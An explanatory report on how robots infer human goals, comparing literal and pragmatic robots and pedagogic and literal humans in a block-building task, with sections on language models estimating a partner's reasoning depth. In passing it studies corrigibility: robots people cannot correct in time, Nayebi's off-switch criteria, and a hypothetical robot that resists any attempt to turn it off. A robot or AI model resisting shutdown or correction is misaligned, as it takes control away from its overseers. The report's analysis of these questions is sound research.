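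This is a small case of the mistake Milli and Dragan warn about, in which a robot infers more strategy in a person's behavior than there is. At these average gains and losses, pragmatic interpretation improves the average result if more than about 14% of the advice consists of instructions, and in the experiment 43% did. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically but took descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, better than any of the listeners tested. Sumers and colleagues suggest the more general fix of adding a preference for the truth to the model of the speaker.

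However, everyone in the experiment was trying to help. A listener that wrongly assumed one or four patches still did better than the literal listener, but neither was tested with a speaker who wasn't teaching at all.

The number of patches a guide thinks about is a planning horizon, which is different from depth of reasoning. Guides who think about one patch or four all consider how a literal listener will respond, so they all have a depth of two. A literal human has a depth of zero, even when planning a hundred moves ahead. The terms are easy to confuse because *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses "planning depth" for the number of steps a person looks ahead. Its method infers this number along with the reward and lets it change from one situation to the next, whereas Tian's drivers keep the same level throughout a merge.

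### Language models that estimate a partner's depth

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other minds, and its "order" is the depth of that reasoning. Mu and colleagues show that two language-model agents can fail to coordinate even when they reason to the same depth. In their simplest game, the agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds, and they earn 5 points whenever their choices differ.

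Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent reacts to its partner's last choice and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. Two order-0 agents therefore keep switching together, and two order-1 agents keep waiting for each other to switch. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, just as an order-0 agent would.

When each agent saw only its partner's last choice, pairs whose orders differed by exactly one earned all 75 points, and every other pair earned none. The pattern was similar in harder tasks. In a game where two agents had to cross a small grid without blocking each other, pairs one order apart finished in about 6 steps. Other pairs averaged 23 to 30 steps, where 30 meant failure.

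Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It predicts what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do next and tracks which predictions are correct. One version always assumes the order with the fewest errors so far. A second version multiplies an order's weight by about 0.37 after each wrong prediction and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. This way of updating the weights is close to the Bayesian update for a robot that already knows the goal.

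Both versions earned at least 70 points on average with partners of any fixed order. Orders 0 and 2 look alike in this game, but this did not matter because the same response suits both. When paired with a copy of itself, the first version earned nothing because both copies kept changing their estimates in step. The second version earned 68 points because its random choices could break the pattern.

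Depth mattered less when the agents had three options, two of which would avoid a clash. Pairs that had earned nothing before now earned 40 to 66 points. The researchers also made the language model's choices more random in this test, so the extra option may not explain the whole change.

Estimating a player's depth of reasoning from past behavior can be hard for a language model even in games where players at different levels choose different actions. Zhang and Sarkar designed four such games. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points, plus 24 more for naming a number exactly two below the other player's. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player 68 and a level-2 player 66.

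They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models either read a description of the opponent's level or saw 30 of the opponent's past moves, which were somewhat noisy but enough to identify the level. The table shows how often the models chose the correct action, as a range across the four.

| Game | Description of the level | 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a number | 49–91% | 81–91% |
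| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models were usually off by only one level in the auction, but nearly always by more than one when dividing the 20 points. Each model did better in the rounds where its written reasoning covered what the opponent expected it to do.

People find this hard too. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. People adapted well to the level-0 program, partly to level 1 and not detectably to level 2. GPT-5 adapted to all three and scored higher against those that reasoned more deeply. The DeepSeek model's scores fell steeply as its opponents' depth of reasoning increased.

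A correct answer can also make a model's reasoning look deeper than it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched together as someone moved the cake, the answer is its new location, and a model can find it without tracking four sets of beliefs. In one existing test, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions, which nest four people's beliefs in this way, depended on a separate event for each person's belief.

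You et al. wrote questions that could not be answered with a shortcut. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions but only 20% on fourth-order ones. People who could not reread the stories got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. The models did better when they only had to list who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from the list. This raised average accuracy on the written stories, over all five orders, to 77%, from about 55% when the models reasoned step by step on their own.

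## Building a shape together: the case against the literal robot

A robot usually needs to watch a person make several choices to estimate their depth of reasoning, but in some tasks a single choice settles the outcome. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac used such a task to argue against the literal robot, which can leave a person with no way to get what they want. Lazarski's undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), made an earlier version of the argument.

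The paper responds directly to Milli and Dragan. It accepts that a pragmatic robot may be more sensitive to mistakes about whether the person is teaching, but argues that such a robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

### Four blocks and two shapes

A person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build a shape. The person goes first and wants one of two shapes, A or B, but doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces, so the robot can't learn from the first block which shape the person wants. The robot puts the second block on top of the first, which fits both shapes.

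Each player now has one block left. Shape A needs both of these blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains a point for each block in the right place and loses a point for each one in the wrong place:

| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
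| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The literal robot assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone. Someone who wants A then has only one good move, the side. Someone who wants B has two equally good moves, because they could place the other block afterwards. Let b be the probability that the robot gives to A before the person moves. If the person makes no mistakes and puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

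P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The calculation is the same as for the person on the pavement, who also fitted both possibilities. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the result an inference ceiling, because even a perfectly rational person can't raise the literal robot's belief any further with this move. If the robot starts out 10% sure of A, the ceiling is 18%.

Ceilings of this kind are common. However many goals there are, a literal robot cannot be certain of the person's goal when the person's action is among the best for more than one. Its belief in each of those goals is proportional to the goal's prior probability divided by the number of best actions for that goal.

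But a ceiling matters only if it stops the robot from changing its action. After a side placement, the robot expects a reward of 2P(A) if it adds another side block and 2(1 − P(A)) if it puts its block on top. It therefore builds A only if its belief in A is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3.

Below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it. If they put their block at the side, the robot puts its own on top and completes B. If they put their block on top, the robot becomes certain they want B and completes it with a side block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this robot as incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person can't correct its mistake in time.

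The person could correct it with more choices, but gets only one in this task. Each further choice of the same kind would double the odds on A. At b = 0.1 the odds start at 9 to 1 against A, so A would become the more likely shape after four such choices.

### How one move comes to mean one shape

The pedagogic human in this model teaches only as far as it raises the team's expected reward, and expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes, at a rate set by a parameter β_R. Let x be the probability that the imagined robot adds a side block after a side placement, and y the probability that it adds a top block after a top placement. The person's expected rewards are then:

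| Person's move | If they want A | If they want B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| Top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

Someone who wants A does better with the side, because 2x is positive and −2y is negative. Someone who wants B does better with the top, because y is always smaller than x. A literal robot is certain of B after a top placement but keeps some doubt after a side placement, and that doubt makes it choose the wrong move more often. For example, at b = 0.1 and β_R = 1, x is 0.22 and y is 0.12, so a person who wants B expects 1.76 from the top and 1.56 from the side.

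A person who makes no mistakes always takes the better move, however small the difference. So a side placement signals A and a top placement signals B, although someone working alone towards B would have no preference between the two. A pragmatic robot that sees a side placement becomes certain of A, even if it started out 99% sure of B, and adds a second side block. If it sees a top placement, it becomes certain of B and completes that shape with a side block.

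So the pragmatic robot puts its last block at the side in both cases. A machine with no model of people that always put this block at the side would behave the same way. The person controls the shape because the robot's move is fixed. The literal robot with a prior below 1/3 varies its move, but it always chooses the opposite of the person's, which cancels out their choice.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also suggest how the two players could settle on the same code without discussing it, which Fisac and colleagues had left unexplained in their example of the red and blue buttons. They use the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone involved. Here the focal point is the literal human's behavior, which both players start from. A literal human who wanted A would only ever choose the side. However, this task is an easy test of the idea because,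 unlike with the buttons, no other code would earn the full reward for both shapes.

### Signals that cost nothing

In this task, the person can signal the goal without losing any points. Two side blocks earn the full 2 points if the goal is A, and so does a top block followed by a side block if the goal is B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy. Pedagogy is zero-cost if, for every goal, the team can still earn the same maximum reward after any action that signals that goal as it could have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

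Teaching often does have a cost, like the 0.02 that the person in the office-supplies example gave up.

A game is "action-separable" if every goal has at least one signal, no two goals share a signal, and all the signals are free in this sense. For such games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of best responses produces a human-robot pair that is in equilibrium and earns at least as much as any other pair. The designer starts with the literal human and the literal robot, works out how a pedagogic human would act with that robot, and then works out how a pragmatic robot would respond to that human.

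The proof starts with the person's signal, which makes the robot certain of the goal. Sending the signal doesn't reduce the team's payoff, so the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can earn more than that, and since the person and the robot share a payoff, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

For such tasks, the new algorithm avoids the slow backward planning of Fisac and colleagues. It goes through the combinations of goals, human actions and robot actions only once. It also checks whether the game is action-separable, and reports failure if it isn't. The paper leaves for later work the games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

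The theorem shows that in some tasks a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human, the pair that came first in Milli and Dragan's ranking, do as well as any pair could, and that deeper reasoning would add nothing. But it gives no guarantee for a pragmatic robot whose partner isn't teaching.

### How careful the person has to be

The signal also depends on very small differences in expected reward. A person who wants B prefers the top only because the literal robot they imagine is slightly more likely to make a mistake after a side placement. If that robot never made mistakes and started with a prior below 1/3, it would build B after either move. The person would then have no reason to prefer one move over the other, whichever shape they wanted.

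Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out how rational the person has to be for the signal to survive. Let β_H set how rarely the person makes mistakes. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the difference in expected reward shrinks in proportion to exp(−κβ_R), where

κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b)

β_H therefore has to grow faster than exp(κβ_R), so the person's rationality has to increase exponentially with the robot's. The signal also weakens when the imagined robot acts almost at random, because it then does much the same thing whatever the person does. In that case, β_H has to grow faster than 1/β_R. If b is 1/3 or more, the exponential requirement disappears, because a reliable literal robot would then respond to a side placement by building A, or at least be torn between the two shapes.

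The formulas in the paper also give the point at which the pragmatic robot starts building A after a side placement. For a robot that starts out 10% sure of A, the thresholds are:

| Reliability of the imagined robot (β_R) | Lowest β_H at which the pragmatic robot builds A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | about 650 |

Even the lowest of these assumes a person who almost never errs. At β_H = 10, a person choosing between two options that differ by one point picks the worse one less than once in 20,000 choices. If the robot assumes a more error-prone person, with β_H at 5 and β_R at 1, its belief in A after a side placement is only 28%, so it builds B, as the literal robot does.

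The algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that the person never makes mistakes. The robot then always builds A after a side placement, but only because the designer has assumed that nobody puts a block there by accident or out of indifference. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an earlier forum post, raises a related concern about assistance games in which the person can switch the robot off. It examines how far the robot's willingness to let the person do so depends on assumptions about rationality, cost and whether the game lasts only one round.

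### When nobody is signaling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not test their robot with a literal human, so the payoffs below are this report's own calculations from their reward tables. They apply when b is below 1/3 and people make no mistakes.

A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human always builds the right shape, so the payoff is 2.

A literal robot always builds B. It earns 2 if the person wants B and 0 if they want A, so its average is 2(1 − b) with either kind of human. Teaching doesn't help, because nothing the person does can change what the robot builds.

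A pragmatic robot with a literal human earns 2 if the person wants A, because that person puts a block at the side and the robot adds another. A literal human who wants B puts a block on top half the time, which also earns 2. The other half of the time they put it at the side, the robot builds A, and the team earns 0. The average is

2b + (1 − b) × 1 = 1 + b

At b = 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Robot and human | If they want A | If they want B | Average |
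|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic, pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal, pedagogic | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Literal, literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Pragmatic, literal | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The averages follow the ranking of Milli and Dragan, with a tie in the middle. Assuming wrongly that the person is teaching costs 1 − 3b, and failing to recognize a teacher costs 2b. By the same reasoning as on the lawn, the pragmatic robot does better on average if the share of people who teach is above

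(1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

| Prior for A (b) | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Break-even share of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 14% |

The rarer a goal is, the harder it is to justify the pragmatic robot by its average performance, but the harder it also is to correct the literal robot. If b is above 1/3, both robots put their last block at the side whatever the person does, so it doesn't matter which one the designer chooses.

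If 70% of people taught, as Milli and Dragan estimated for the Show group on the colored tiles, the pragmatic robot would average 1.73 at b = 0.1, slightly less than the literal robot's 1.8. It would do better than the literal robot for priors between about 0.13 and 1/3. But the two tasks are very different, and a robot may also meet people who haven't been asked to teach.

A mixture model is less useful here than on the lawn. A robot that knew what share of people teach would act exactly like the literal robot below the break-even share and exactly like the pragmatic robot above it. It has only two moves, so it can't act on a compromise between the two beliefs. It would do better only if it could learn from earlier behavior whether this person teaches.

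Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that pragmatic robots reduce the overconfidence of literal ones, but this depends on the person. At b = 0.1, the literal robot is 82% sure of B after a side placement, and 82% of literal humans who put a block there do want B. The pragmatic robot is certain of A, so it is overconfident with literal humans.

### Average reward or reachable goals

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they judge robots by different standards. Milli and Dragan compare average payoffs, so a goal that few people have has little effect on the result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether a person can get the robot to pursue any possible goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand, so a goal with a prior of 1% matters as much as one with a prior of 99%.

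In the block task, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot when each is judged by its worst goal. It earns at least 1 for either goal with either kind of human, while the literal robot earns 0 whenever the person wants A. The literal robot had the better worst case on the lawn, but that comparison was between kinds of people, with the loss averaged over goals. In the block task, a robot that answered a side placement with a second side block only two thirds of the time would do better than both, averaging at least 4/3 in every case. However, a person who wanted A would fail to get it a third of the time.

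The pragmatic robot can do better even on average if the prior is wrong, as it did on the lawn. Suppose the robot starts out 10% sure that a person wants A, but a share q of people want A. The literal robot earns 2(1 − q) on average, and the pragmatic robot with literal humans earns 1 + q. The pragmatic robot does better if q is above 1/3, even if nobody teaches. At q = 1/2, it earns 1.5 and the literal robot earns 1. The calculations that favor the literal robot assume that the prior is right, so the case for the pragmatic robot is strongest when the designer has little idea what people want.

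Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their robot as maximally empowering. Researchers in an older tradition define a person's empowerment as the most information their choice of action can convey about what happens next. With a literal robot and a prior below 1/3, both of the person's moves lead to B, so their choice conveys no information about the final shape. With a pragmatic robot, the two moves lead to different shapes, so the choice can convey one bit.

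*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes this older measure for ignoring whether people attain their goals and how limited their reasoning is. It proposes measuring power by people's ability to bring about whatever they might want, given a model of how they behave. The block task shows why the behavior matters. A literal human has the same one bit of control over the pragmatic robot as a pedagogic human but doesn't know it, so half of the literal humans who want B end up with A.

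Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent. The proof concerns a narrower kind of correction, in which a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't seek to press it itself, makes sure that any agents it creates also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its goal. In a game with an off switch, some policies meet every criterion that applies to a single round but do more harm than good on average, and others do good on average but violate at least one criterion.

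The block task shows the same independence between reward and ease of steering. At b = 0.1, the literal robot earns a high average reward but is impossible to steer, while the pragmatic robot with a literal human earns much less but is easy to steer. The task has no off switch, though, and a robot could let people choose between A and B while resisting any attempt to turn it off.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent of a certain design benefits people on average if shutting down is also not harmful on average and the person is vigilant, meaning they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than stopping. The pragmatic robot depends on the person in a similar way, because control over the final shape helps only if the person uses it.

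### Keeping both shapes possible by other means

The literal robot's failure also depends on where it put its own first block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let it choose freely between the top and the side, since a block in either place belongs to both shapes. The choice makes a large difference if the robot already leans towards one shape, although they describe the two cases as symmetrical.

Suppose a literal robot that assigns shape A a 10% probability puts its first block at the side instead of on top. Shape A now needs one more block at the side and one on top, while shape B needs two on top. If the person puts a block at the side, only A explains that move, so the robot builds A. If they put a block on top, the robot assigns B an even higher probability and builds B. A person who understands this can get either shape.

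The literal robot's average rises from 1.8 to 2 with a pedagogic human, matching the pragmatic robot's, and from 1.8 to 1.9 with a literal human. Whatever its prior, a literal robot can avoid the trap in this way if it places its first block so that the likelier shape is the one that needs two more blocks in the same kind of place. The literal robot in the paper misses this move because it plans as if all its uncertainty would disappear straight afterwards, whereas the best response to a literal human over the whole task would take that uncertainty into account. Not every task will offer such a first move, but in this one the literal robot does worse as much because of its short-sighted planning as because of its model of people.

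A robot could also skip its turn after an ambiguous side placement, so that the person could put the last block in the right place. This would keep both shapes possible but leave the person with more of the work. The robot in the block task has to place a block, although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically choose not to act after seeing a very unexpected action.

People in a similar game often do wait. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, recruited pairs of people to rearrange ten colored blocks in three rooms. One player, the principal, had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The helper could move a block or pass. The researchers analyzed 80 pairs, who each played ten games. Helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns and about a quarter of their turns overall. The researchers suggest that helpers wanted more evidence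 before acting, though some may have been unsure which goals were possible.

### Whether people would send the signal

All the evidence in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's paper is computational. They calculate what the two robots would believe for different priors and levels of human rationality, and no people take part. The calculations confirm that the theory works for the simulated humans it describes, but they can't show whether a real person who wanted B would put a block on top to avoid a misunderstanding.

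Kumar and Steyvers's experiment comes closer to answering that, because principals could often choose between several moves that brought the goal equally close. As in the block task, they could then signal their goal without slowing progress toward it. For example, a principal who wants the blue blocks in room C can move a blue block there, which fits six of the 48 possible goals, or move a green block that is covering a blue one, which fits twelve. The researchers asked the players to cooperate and share the work but didn't ask them to teach. Even so, principals' useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random would have (p = .002).

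This suggests that people tend to signal without being told to when it doesn't hinder the task. But the more informative move may also be the one that comes to mind first. Moving a blue block to room C is an obvious step towards getting the blue blocks there, whereas uncovering one takes some planning, so a literal human might prefer the direct move too. The comparison with random moves can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show what share of people were signaling, which a designer would need to know to compare averages.

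An experiment on the block task could measure that share. Researchers would give people shape B as their goal and count how often they put their block on top. Literal humans would do so half the time and pedagogic humans nearly always. If people chose the top 80% of the time, for example, that would suggest that about 60% of them were signaling, provided they had no other reason to prefer the top. Milli and Dragan do not appear to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have run the experiment yet.
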